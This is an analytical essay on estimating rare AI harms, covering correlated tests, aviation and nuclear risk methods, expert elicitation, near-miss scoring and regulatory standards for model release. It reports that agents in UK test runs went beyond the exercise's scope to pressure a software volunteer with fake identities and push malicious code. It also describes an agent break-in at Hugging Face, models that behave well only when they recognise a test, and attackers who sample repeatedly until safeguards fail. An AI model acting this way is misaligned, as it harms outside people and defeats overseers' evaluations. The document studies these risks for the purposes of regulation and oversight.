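Passing every test can reduce confidence in a system if the tests might be too similar. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that this eventually happens if the assessor starts with too little confidence. For example, a bad system that fails 1% of the time has a 99% chance of passing 100,000 tests if they are so alike that it passes either all of them or none. A good system that fails independently, on average once in 100,000 tests, has only a 37% chance of passing them all. Passing all 100,000 therefore makes it more likely than before that the system is bad and the tests are repetitive.

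### How aviation handles software

An aviation rule requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which engineers read as a limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour. They apply this limit to equipment but not to mistakes in software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes an aviation standard that gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from how a program was developed, because the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed". Developers must instead follow prescribed practices for building and checking software, with stricter practices where a failure would be more dangerous.

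Littlewood and Strigini object that regulators demand a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can demonstrate it, accept evidence that doesn't establish it. Good practices probably produce better software, but that doesn't imply a particular failure rate. If a method has succeeded all ten times a company has used it, an observer with no earlier opinion of the method should give it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding next time. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the industry still wasn't collecting basic evidence, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

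Some engineers object that asking for a number wastes money and tempts people to deceive themselves. The objection is reasonable if the number is 1 in a billion, but a weaker result can still be useful. If the evidence supports only 1 in 10,000, officials can openly accept that figure for a new system, restrict its use, or keep it out of service. Littlewood and Strigini also argue that the limit on what engineers can demonstrate varies with the software, because a short program in a reactor's protection system is much easier to check than an air traffic control network.

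Aviation's reliance on developers' practices is more convincing than its logic alone would make it, because airlines fly enough to reveal practices that don't work. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice also rely on developers' practices rather than a failure rate, but AI has no comparable operating record for checking whether those practices prevent catastrophes.

### The British test runs of July 2026

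A recent series of tests shows how little we can learn from a measured failure rate. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven advanced models on a difficult hacking exercise in simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the internet.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a project volunteer to approve the code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions it catalogued caused real harm.

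| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would be roughly 4% to 15%. But 8.2% is an average that depends on how often AISI used each model. If AISI had used only Mythos 5, and the model had behaved the same way, there would have been about 26 such runs instead of 10. The clean runs are also weak evidence that the other models are safe. By the rule of three, 44 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%, and the five models averaged only about nine runs each.

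The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 40 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 3% to 21%.

The 8.2% figure can't be applied to ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond the exercise's scope. None of these conditions arise when someone asks a chatbot to edit a letter, though several may when a company gives an agent a hard task, broad access and little supervision. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behavior is in other settings.

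The runs show that the behavior is possible and that it was not extremely rare under these conditions. If the true rate had been 1 in 10,000 per run, the chance of seeing at least one such run among 122 would have been about 1%. AISI had not expected behavior this severe, so it had good reason to tighten its controls even without knowing the rate in public use.

### Users and attackers don't behave like random tests

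A developer can test a model on a random sample of ordinary requests, but an attacker chooses requests that are likely to work. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, a tester who sends it once will almost certainly see a safe one. An attacker who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that repeated sampling eventually draws harmful answers from models that seemed safe. Attackers can also share wording that works, which changes the mix of requests the model receives and makes earlier test results less relevant.

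Rare failures can also happen often in ordinary use, because people send language models billions of queries a day. If one model receives a billion queries a day and fails on 1 in 10,000, it fails 100,000 times a day.

Researchers can reduce the number of trials they need by making failures more common and then correcting for it. Suppose they steer a model so that each harmful answer becomes 1,000 times more likely, and 100 out of 10,000 answers are harmful. Dividing the 1% rate by 1,000 gives an estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the original model. Without steering, they would need about 100,000 trials to see one harmful answer. In practice the correction differs between answers, and the estimate can leave out failures that the steering doesn't produce.

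The result also depends on which prompts the researchers use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) used a rare-event method to estimate how likely 12 models were to give answers that consumed extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially between models and between sets of prompts. A regulator therefore can't compare two developers' failure rates unless both developers tested their models on comparable prompts.

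### New versions and recognized tests

Test results strictly apply only to the version tested. Running 1,000 independent tests a day for six months without a failure can support an upper bound of about 1 in 60,000 on the failure rate per test. If the developer then releases a retrained model, it can't simply add the next six months of tests to the old total, because even a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes.

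Some of the evidence from an old version may still be useful for assessing a new one. Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to cases where an assessor partly knows how the new version's failure rate relates to the old version's. Claiming such knowledge is easier to justify for a small change to a filter than for a new model with abilities the old one lacked. A regulator could require full testing after major changes and shorter tests after minor ones, but it would need a rule for telling the two apart.

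Tests are also less informative if a model recognizes them and behaves differently. Suppose a model passes 30,000 tests but recognizes 90% of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 3,000 provide evidence about its behavior in real use, so the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognizes 99%, the bound rises to 1 in 100. Testers can't make this correction reliably, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

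A model can also behave worse when it wrongly believes it is being tested. An agent that mistakes a real person for part of a fictional exercise may do things it would otherwise avoid. AISI doesn't know to what extent its agents believed they were acting in a fictional scenario, and its early analysis had mixed results. The rate in its runs could therefore be higher or lower than it would be if the same agents knew their targets were real.

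Tests based on real requests should be harder for a model to recognize as tests. OpenAI uses such simulations to estimate how often its models misbehave, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* notes that the simulations become uninformative when the behavior is rare enough. A developer can add dangerous situations to the tests, but the tests then look less like ordinary use and may be easier to recognize.

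## Estimating rare harms from scenarios, expert judgement and near misses

Testing can measure how often a model's safeguards fail, but the risk of an attack also depends on how many people attempt one and how many of them could carry it out. Nuclear reactor analysts faced a similar problem because core damage was too rare for them to estimate its frequency by counting past cases. They used event and fault trees to calculate it from the frequencies of smaller failures. Researchers are now trying to break AI catastrophes down into smaller events in the same way.

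### An invented misuse case

Suppose a regulator wants to estimate how often a model will contribute to an attack that kills more than 50 people. The figures in this table are invented, and each percentage applies only to the attempts that remain after the previous row.

| Part of the estimate | Invented figure | Expected number left each year |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts at such an attack | 10 a year | 10 |
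| Attempts in which the model could give decisive help | 5% | 0.5 |
| Attempts that get past the model's safeguards | 10% | 0.05 |
| Attempts that then succeed | 2% | 0.001 |

The estimate is 10 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.001 attacks a year, or 1 in 1,000. It leaves out attacks that would succeed without the model, so it measures marginal risk.

The 2% applies to attackers who have got past the safeguards and received the model's help. They are probably more skilled and persistent than the average attacker, so an analyst who used the average attacker's success rate would underestimate the risk.

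Each part of the estimate needs its own evidence. Analysts can use police and intelligence records to estimate how many people attempt attacks, although these records leave out people who were never caught. Experimenters can measure how much a model helps novices by comparing how those with and without one perform a harmless laboratory task. Testers can try to defeat the model's safeguards. Analysts have only a few past attacks from which to estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, so they must rely heavily on expert judgement.

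### How far off the product could be

An error factor is the ratio of an estimate's 95th percentile to its median. If the median estimate of 10% for safeguards has an error factor of 5, there is a 5% chance that the true figure is above 50%.

Suppose all four parts have an error factor of 5, their errors are independent, and each follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten). Some errors then cancel, so the spread on that scale grows only with the square root of the number of parts. With four parts, the spread doubles, which gives the product an error factor of 5² = 25. The 90% range runs from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 40 a year.

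If all four errors go in the same direction, they multiply to a factor of 5⁴ = 625, and the top of the range is about 0.6 attacks a year. This could happen if the same experts supplied all four figures and were too optimistic about each.

The regulator also has to say which figure it will compare with the limit. The median in the independent case is 1 in 1,000, but the mean is about 1 in 150, because a true risk 25 times above the median raises the mean far more than one 25 times below the median lowers it. Both figures exceed a limit of 1 in 10,000, but there is still about a 12% chance that the true risk is below that limit, so the developer could honestly argue that the model might be safe enough.

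Even if better testing established the safeguards' failure rate exactly, uncertainty in the other three parts would still leave an error factor of about 16.

### Turning the limit into a test

The same calculation can also be used to find the highest failure rate a limit permits for the safeguards. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and the other three figures stay the same, that rate is 0.0001 ÷ (10 × 0.05 × 0.02) = 0.01, or 1% of attempts. By the rule of three, about 300 independent trials without a failure would support the claim that the failure rate is at most 1%, at 95% confidence.

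The safeguards' failure rate is then a surrogate measure, like core damage frequency for deaths near a reactor. A developer can test this rate before release, unlike the yearly chance of an attack. But the surrogate is valid only while the other figures are. If the number of serious attempts rises from 10 a year to 40, the permitted failure rate falls to 0.25%, and the developer needs 1,200 trials without a failure.

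A cautious regulator could also allow for doubt about the other three parts. Their combined error factor is about 16, so the permitted failure rate would fall from 1% to about 1 in 1,600. Supporting that rate would take about 4,900 trials without a failure, which is still realistic for many kinds of test.

However, each trial has to resemble a serious attempt, not a single question typed into a chatbot. A determined attacker might spend weeks looking for a way past the safeguards. If each of 300 trials takes a skilled tester one week, the program takes about six person-years. The testers also have to work separately, because 300 people trying the same trick provide little more evidence than one.

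Attackers can share methods for defeating safeguards. Suppose the safeguards normally fail in 1% of attempts, but there is a 5% chance that somebody publishes a method that defeats them for everyone all year. The average failure rate is then 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. The developer would have to show both that the safeguards usually work and that it could detect and block such a method quickly.

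In 2025, Campos and colleagues proposed a similar link between limits and tests, in which a higher score on a test of dangerous ability requires more effective safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses their terms, "key risk indicator" for the danger and "key control indicator" for the safeguards.

In the invented case, the risk indicator might be a test score showing that the model could give decisive help in 5% of attempts. The matching control indicator is a safeguard failure rate of at most 1%. Campos and colleagues want a risk model to justify each pair of levels, with a safety margin. Without a risk model, a company could set the maximum failure rate at 1% or 10% and be unable to show that either was low enough.

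### Published risk models for AI

In an early attempt, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors to place each risk in broad bands of likelihood and severity, such as powers of ten, instead of estimating exact probabilities. Assessors start from a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access, and trace how these could lead to harm. They also work backwards from possible harms to find paths they missed. A workbook combines the results into a report card and records the assumptions behind them.

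They chose bands because AI has no failure records like those for reactor parts. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

Bands make it harder to claim false precision, and they are probably good enough to sort risks into groups. They are less useful for judging whether a risk near a limit exceeds it. If an assessor multiplies four probabilities, each known only to within a factor of ten, the highest and lowest possible results differ by a factor of 10,000.

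Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) made a more detailed attempt in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a powerful state. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They divided the chance of success into steps, using a standard catalogue of 14 attacker objectives, such as gaining access and moving through a network.

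The researchers first used police reports, security companies' data and case studies to estimate the damage without AI. They then estimated how each figure would change if attackers had a model with a given score on one of two hacking benchmarks. They used a computer to draw thousands of values from the experts' ranges and multiply them, which gave a range for the total.

With the best AI available in autumn 2025, the estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It appeared to fall in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because of a flaw in the method. The researchers used language models to simulate most of the experts, and the models often produced narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average even when AI made little difference.

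Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, so the results show what could happen if safeguards failed completely. To apply these results to a release, a regulator would have to account for the chance that attackers get past the safeguards, as the invented case does.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. It calculates that giving the public ordinary access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to use safeguards and checks on users to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level.

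The 1.5% limit depends heavily on the starting figure, although it looks like something an auditor could test. The outside estimate ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The permitted access would be about 7% at the lower end and about 0.7% at the upper end. The researchers also chose the other main inputs themselves and describe them as illustrative.

Anterola and colleagues take their $1 billion limit from California's SB 53, where it applies to damage from a single incident. The $68 billion is a yearly total, and almost three-quarters of it comes from common crimes such as phishing, where each incident would cost far less than $1 billion. A company could therefore exceed the limit without creating much risk of the catastrophes that SB 53 covers. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and treat $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

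The proposed rule would require stronger safeguards once a model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network within a fixed computing budget. It doesn't depend on the dollar figures. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, while earlier models never did. This capability threshold is easier to defend than the 1.5% figure because anyone with the same test can check whether a model meets it. But it doesn't measure how much risk remains after the developer adds the safeguards.

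For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues built a similar chain of steps but found too little evidence to put numbers on it. Language models mostly help with information, while several steps also require materials and practical skill. If an attacker has a 25% chance of completing the information steps and a 1% chance of completing the rest, perfect information raises the overall chance only from 0.25% to 1%. The remaining steps may be easier than they look, because attackers can choose between routes. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 27% chance that at least one works.

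### Asking experts for probabilities

Most of the uncertain figures in these models come from experts. A common way to collect them is a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see each other's answers and then revise their own. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled discussion as the method's core principles. Anonymity helps because a junior researcher may hesitate to contradict a famous one.

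Murray and colleagues ran such a study for one of their nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each question, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the chance that the truth lay between them. They then discussed their reasons online and answered again. With ten parts to estimate at five levels of AI ability, one scenario could require 50 sets of answers from each expert.

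The experts agreed more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. They also differed in how well they recognized their own uncertainty. Experts should usually give wider ranges when their answers are further from everyone else's, but the correlation between range width and distance from the other answers varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One participant estimated that AI would reduce a figure to a third of its original level, apparently because they had overlooked the original level.

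Simulated experts are much cheaper than human ones. Murray and colleagues gave a language model five invented professional backgrounds and asked it the same questions. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, the total would be about 37 times lower if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were all 70% lower. In the study, the human and simulated totals could differ by more than a factor of ten.

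Using AI to estimate the danger of AI also creates a conflict that better forecasting would not remove. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that the model making the estimate may share its design with the model being assessed. The estimating model could repeat the same blind spots or favor a particular result.

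A larger panel reduces the effect of any one expert's mistake, but not of a mistake in the questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries how severe various harms would be over five years, with and without practical efforts to reduce them. Its "severe" category covered financial losses up to $10 billion, and its "catastrophic" category started at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no obvious category to choose.

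It is also hard to check how well experts predict disasters. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. But suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10,000. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a 99.0% chance if the first expert is right and a 99.9% chance if the second is, so a decade without one would barely help show which expert is right.

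Organizers can instead score experts on related questions whose answers are already known or soon will be, and give more weight to the experts who do better. For AI, the questions might be about how many people will complete a laboratory task with a model's help, or when a model will pass a certain test. Consistently bad answers would be a reason to doubt an expert's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 risk, though good answers would not prove that the expert can judge such a risk.

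A 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and experienced forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. With safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell back to about 0.4%.

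Most of the experts had not expected AI to reach that level before 2030, but tests indicated that a model had already done so by the time the study appeared. By the experts' own reasoning, then, the higher figure already applied when many of them would have given the lower one. Underestimating AI progress doesn't show that their 1.5% is wrong, because predicting progress is a different skill from judging what people would do with AI.

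Estimates for cyberattacks are also going out of date quickly. In autumn 2025, Murray and colleagues took 55% as the best score on one of their benchmarks and treated a model that could solve nearly everything as a future possibility. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues put the best score at about 93%. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking for risk estimates at several levels of ability and then testing which level a model has reached.

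### What the nuclear regulator learns from near misses

A near miss can provide evidence about a disaster that has not happened. The NRC's precursor program examines such events at American reactors and estimates how likely each was to end in core damage. Analysts rerun the plant's risk model with the faults the plant actually had, as they did for Davis-Besse. They give each system that worked its usual chance of failing, because it might not work next time.

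The simplified plant described earlier has two high-pressure pumps and a backup that fails 5% of the time. If there is a leak and the pumps work, the event scores 0.0001 × 0.05, or 5 in a million. If both pumps fail and the backup saves the core, the event scores 5%. The second leak is therefore rated 10,000 times more serious, even though neither harms anyone.

Analysts can also add such scores. Suppose a group of reactors runs for 1,000 reactor-years and has one event scored at 6 in 1,000, as Davis-Besse was, and 20 events scored at 2 in 10,000 each. The total is 0.01, and dividing it by 1,000 reactor-years suggests a core damage frequency of roughly 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

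Scoring near misses with a risk model uses far more of the record than counting meltdowns, because a count would be zero. But the scores depend on the model, so an event on a path the analysts never considered will not get a high score. The method also requires someone to notice the event and pass on the warning, which didn't happen before Three Mile Island.

### Scoring the Hugging Face break-in

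In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. The incident fell far short of the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage that most American proposals use as a threshold. But the agents completed part of a path to such harm by attacking a real company's systems.

An analyst could assume the break-in has happened and estimate the chance of each remaining step. The figures below are invented to show how two reasonable analysts might disagree.

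| Remaining step | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| The agents alter something that many other organizations use | 10% | 30% |
| Nobody stops the damage from spreading | 10% | 30% |
| The damage exceeds $1 billion or kills more than 50 people | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that the break-in becomes a catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 27 in 1,000 |

The scores differ by a factor of 27, although the analysts' estimates for each step differ by only a factor of three. A nuclear analyst would have test records for the backup pumps, but there is no similar record of how often defenders catch AI agents in time. The score is therefore mainly useful for comparing incidents and finding the weakest barrier.

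To narrow the range, investigators would have to find out what stopped the agents and whether it would work again. In the British test runs of July 2026, a project volunteer refused to approve an agent's malicious code, which was a barrier the testers had not planned. If one volunteer in ten would have approved the code, an analyst should give that barrier a 10% chance of failing, even though it worked this time.

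The analyst also needs to know how often such events happen. If break-ins that score 1 in 1,000 happen once a year, they alone produce ten times the risk that an annual limit of 1 in 10,000 allows. If they happen once a decade, they produce all the risk the limit allows. If a developer fixes the fault that allowed a break-in, the old score is less useful for estimating future risk.

Jackson and colleagues find that AI near misses are poorly documented, and reporting rules as narrow as SB 53's don't improve the documentation. To estimate rare harms from near misses, a regulator would also need reports of harmless events, and data on how many agents were running and for how long. Developers would be more willing to provide this information if reporting an event promptly did not automatically lead to a fine.

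### Missing scenarios and linked steps

Adding up the risks from individual scenarios gives the total risk only if the list of scenarios is complete. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current AI risk models may therefore produce lower bounds. Suppose a developer estimates a risk of 3 in 100,000 from its five main scenarios, and the scenarios it missed add another 6 in 100,000. The total of 9 in 100,000 is just under a limit of 1 in 10,000, while the developer's estimate was less than a third of that limit.

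Developers don't seem to search very hard for missing scenarios. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. SaferAI scored twelve company frameworks, and most received close to zero for commitments to look for unknown risks. A regulator could require outside teams to search for new scenarios and could reserve part of the limit for scenarios nobody has found. The size of that reserve would be a judgement, much like a safety margin in engineering.

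Ignoring dependence between steps can also make a risk look too low. Suppose an attack needs two skills, and an AI model can supply each in 10% of cases. If these cases are unrelated, the model can supply both skills in 1% of cases, but if the same general ability determines both, it could supply both in 10%. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence and that this is "rarely justified", because an AI model that can write malicious software can probably also help hide it.

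Measuring every link between parts would require a lot of data, since five parts have 10 possible pairs and ten parts have 45. Murray and colleagues account for some of the dependence by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded and that the model has a certain benchmark score. This is better than multiplying unrelated averages, but it is demanding for an expert who already has to answer 50 questions.

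### Loss of control

The scenario method works less well for loss of control. A misuse scenario starts with a person who wants to cause harm, and analysts can at least estimate how many such people there are. An AI system could escape control through an accident, a badly specified task or a goal that nobody intended it to have. Researchers have not agreed on the steps that would lead to loss of control, and Jackson and colleagues note that there are no historical cases from which to work them out.

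Experts disagree even when they consider the same scenarios. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) gave experts five scenarios in which an AI system persuades people to make decisions that weaken human control. The experts disagreed substantially about several of them and had mixed opinions about which carried the most risk. Averaging their answers into a single estimate would hide the possibility that they imagined quite different events.

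A measure of behavior might serve as a surrogate for rare harms. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scored 13 models on behaviors that might lead to loss of control, then tested them in 20 contained scenarios designed to provoke failures. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84. With only 13 models, that estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval roughly 0.54 to 0.95), but the link is unlikely to be due to chance.

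A regulator could use such a score to decide which models to examine more closely. It couldn't turn the score into a yearly probability, because nobody knows how often the simulated situations will arise in real use, or whether a model would behave the same way there. For these risks, it may be more practical to require specific barriers, such as restricted network access and a shutdown system that the model cannot alter. The AEC took a similar approach to reactors before it could calculate their risk.

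### Estimates made by the developer

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer low figures. In the invented case, the estimated risk is 1 in 1,000 and the limit is 1 in 10,000. If the developer halved its estimate for each of the four parts, the estimated risk would fall to 1 in 16,000 and meet the limit. Each change would be well within the error factor of 5, so an outsider might not be able to show that any of them was wrong.

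Few companies have strong internal checks against this. Seven of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored received 0% for the role of internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also 0%. A company may have better arrangements than its framework describes, but a regulator could not rely on them without evidence.

The regulator could remove much of the temptation to choose favourable figures by setting those that do not depend on a particular developer. It could publish one estimate of how many people attempt attacks and another of how often they succeed once they have help. Outside testers would measure how much each developer's model helps and how often its safeguards fail. This would also make developers' results comparable, since a company could no longer meet the limit by assuming fewer attackers than its competitors do.

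If a shared estimate is wrong, it is wrong for every developer at once. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend using several risk models with different assumptions. If one team estimates a risk of 1 in 5,000 and another 1 in 50,000, they can compare each part of their models to find where they disagree. If the whole difference comes from their estimates of the number of attackers, the regulator knows that more testing of the safeguards will not resolve it.

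## Three kinds of standard applied to one release decision

Suppose a developer wants to sell public access to a new model. Outside assessors estimate the yearly chance that the model will contribute to an attack that kills more than 50 people. Their median estimate is 5 in 100,000, with an error factor of 20. These figures are invented, but that much uncertainty is realistic, since the earlier four-part misuse estimate had an error factor of 25.

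The 95th percentile is the median multiplied by the error factor, 5 in 100,000 × 20, or 1 in 1,000. If the assessors' uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, its spread is σ = ln 20 ÷ 1.645 ≈ 1.82. The mean is then the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2) ≈ 5.25, or about 2.6 in 10,000.

### The decision under each standard

If the law requires only "adequate protection", an official can lawfully approve or refuse the model. One official might approve it because the public already uses other models with similar risk estimates. Another might refuse because a 1 in 20 chance that the true risk is above 1 in 1,000 is hard to call reasonable assurance. A third might ask for another safeguard and then approve the model without recording how much risk remains.

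A binding limit of 1 in 10,000 a year doesn't settle this case either, because the model passes if the official compares the limit with the median and fails if the official uses the mean. The law therefore has to specify which figure to use.

| Figure that counts | Value for this model | Result | Highest median that would pass with the same error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 in 100,000 | Pass | 10 in 100,000 |
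| Mean | 26 in 100,000 | Fail | 1.9 in 100,000 |
| 95th percentile | 100 in 100,000 | Fail | 0.5 in 100,000 |

Under an open-ended standard with 1 in 10,000 as published guidance, the official starts from that number but may depart from it for stated reasons. If the guidance uses the mean, this model's estimated risk is 2.6 times the number. The official could refuse the release, approve it and explain why, or approve a smaller one. A smaller release seems best, because it lowers the risk and could produce the evidence the estimate lacks.

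### Choosing the figure that counts

A median rule is met if the risk is more likely than not to be below the limit. The chance of that is 65% for this model, so it meets the rule. Civil courts decide many disputes on a more-likely-than-not basis, but the rule takes no account of how bad the other 35% of cases could be.

A second, better understood model might have a median of 9 in 100,000 and an error factor of only 2, which gives a mean of just under 10 in 100,000. Under a median rule, the first model counts as safer, even though it would contribute to 2.7 times as many attacks on average.

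The mean predicts the number of attacks across many decisions. If a regulator approved 100 models like the first one, it should expect an attack about once in 38 years, whereas the median would give once in 200 years. The NRC uses mean estimates when it applies its health objectives, and the mean is probably the best default for AI too.

A rule based on the mean depends heavily on the worst possibilities, which assessors understand least. In this case, 57% of the mean comes from the top 5% of the distribution. A 95th-percentile rule avoids averaging over those possibilities, but it would block almost any poorly understood model. With an error factor of 20, the median would have to be 20 times lower than the limit, or below 1 in 200,000.

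Reducing uncertainty can help a developer meet a standard based on the mean or the 95th percentile. If better evidence cut this model's error factor from 20 to below 7 and left the median unchanged, the mean would fall below 1 in 10,000, but the developer would be no closer to meeting a standard based on the median.

### The economics of rules and standards

The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow gave the best-known economic account of this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge or official decides what a standard requires when a case arises. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time somebody has to apply it or predict what it will require. Rules therefore save work overall when the same question comes up often.

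Suppose a study to set a risk limit costs $20 million and cuts the cost of each release decision from $3 million to $1 million. The study pays for itself after ten decisions, which takes one year if five developers each release two models a year. But if the science changes so fast that the regulator must repeat the study every six months, it never pays for itself.

A binding risk limit is only partly a rule in Kaplow's sense. It fixes in advance how much risk is acceptable, but an official must still work out how risky each model is, which is harder and more expensive. A capability threshold, such as a maximum score on a pathogen test, would be fully a rule and cheap to apply, but it limits risk only indirectly.

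Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, treat the choice between principles and rules as a spectrum. They recommend starting with high-level principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge grows. In the meantime, regulators and third parties would closely oversee how developers comply, and governments would urgently build regulators' expertise. The recommendation rests partly on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.

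They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and information. Both assumptions count against starting with principles, because a developer that knows more than its regulator can argue that almost anything complies with a general principle. The approach therefore works only if regulators can oversee developers effectively from the start. A government that adopts the principles first and hires the experts years later would spend those years with general rules and without enough expertise to judge whether developers comply.

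Schuett and colleagues also point out that some requirements can be more specific than others. So a regulator could already make binding rules about the form of a risk estimate, such as which scenarios it must cover and whether it must state a mean, while leaving open how much risk is acceptable.

### Predictability, gaming and accountability

A developer planning an expensive training run wants to know whether it will be able to sell the resulting model. A standard of "adequate protection" gives it little guidance. A numerical limit gives it a target, but the outcome still depends on the assessors' judgment. If they gave the hypothetical model the same median with an error factor of 5, the mean would fall to 8 in 100,000 and the model would pass.

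Two developers with equally dangerous models could therefore get opposite decisions because one hired more confident assessors. A common method for stating uncertainty would do more for equal treatment than a very precise limit would.

Developers may also tune their models to pass. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn that companies may keep models just below a training-compute threshold. They add that a law that applies only to models with dangerous properties gives developers a reason not to look for those properties. Their argument concerns which developers a law should cover, but a limit at release creates the same incentive. If this developer found a new attack route that doubled its estimate, even the median would reach the limit.

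An open-ended standard doesn't remove that incentive, because an official who learned of the new route might also refuse the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies based on a measure such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company would then remain covered whatever it found, but the regulator would still need a standard for each release.

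The few companies that build frontier models would deal with the same officials repeatedly, so the officials might come to share the companies' view of risk. An open-ended standard gives officials who do the most room to favor the companies. A binding limit makes favoritism easier to see, but companies can still lobby over how assessors count attackers or model their success, and few outsiders follow such details.

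The public can hold officials to account under any of the three standards if officials publish their estimates. If officials reported only a "pass" under a binding limit, the public would not see the difference between a median of 5 in 100,000 and a mean of 26 in 100,000. Guidance has an added advantage if officials must explain departures from it, because each explanation shows what extra risk they accepted and why. But if they grant every application an exception, the number in the guidance has no effect on their decisions. A yearly list of exceptions would show whether this was happening.

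Guidance is also quicker to revise. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe the usual timetable for a major federal rule: up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment (180 for complex rules), and up to 90 more days of review. Together these steps can take seven months to a year, not counting drafting. General statements of policy don't need a comment period. However, if officials treat guidance as binding in practice, a court may decide that it is a rule and should have gone through the full procedure.

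### What a court could review

Until 2024, American courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still give weight to an agency's reading if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time.

The decision allows for open-ended standards. The Court recognized that Congress sometimes deliberately gives an agency discretion, for example by using a flexible term such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then determines the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. "Adequate" seems to be a similar term, so a court would probably let an AI regulator decide how much protection is adequate, as courts have done for reactors.

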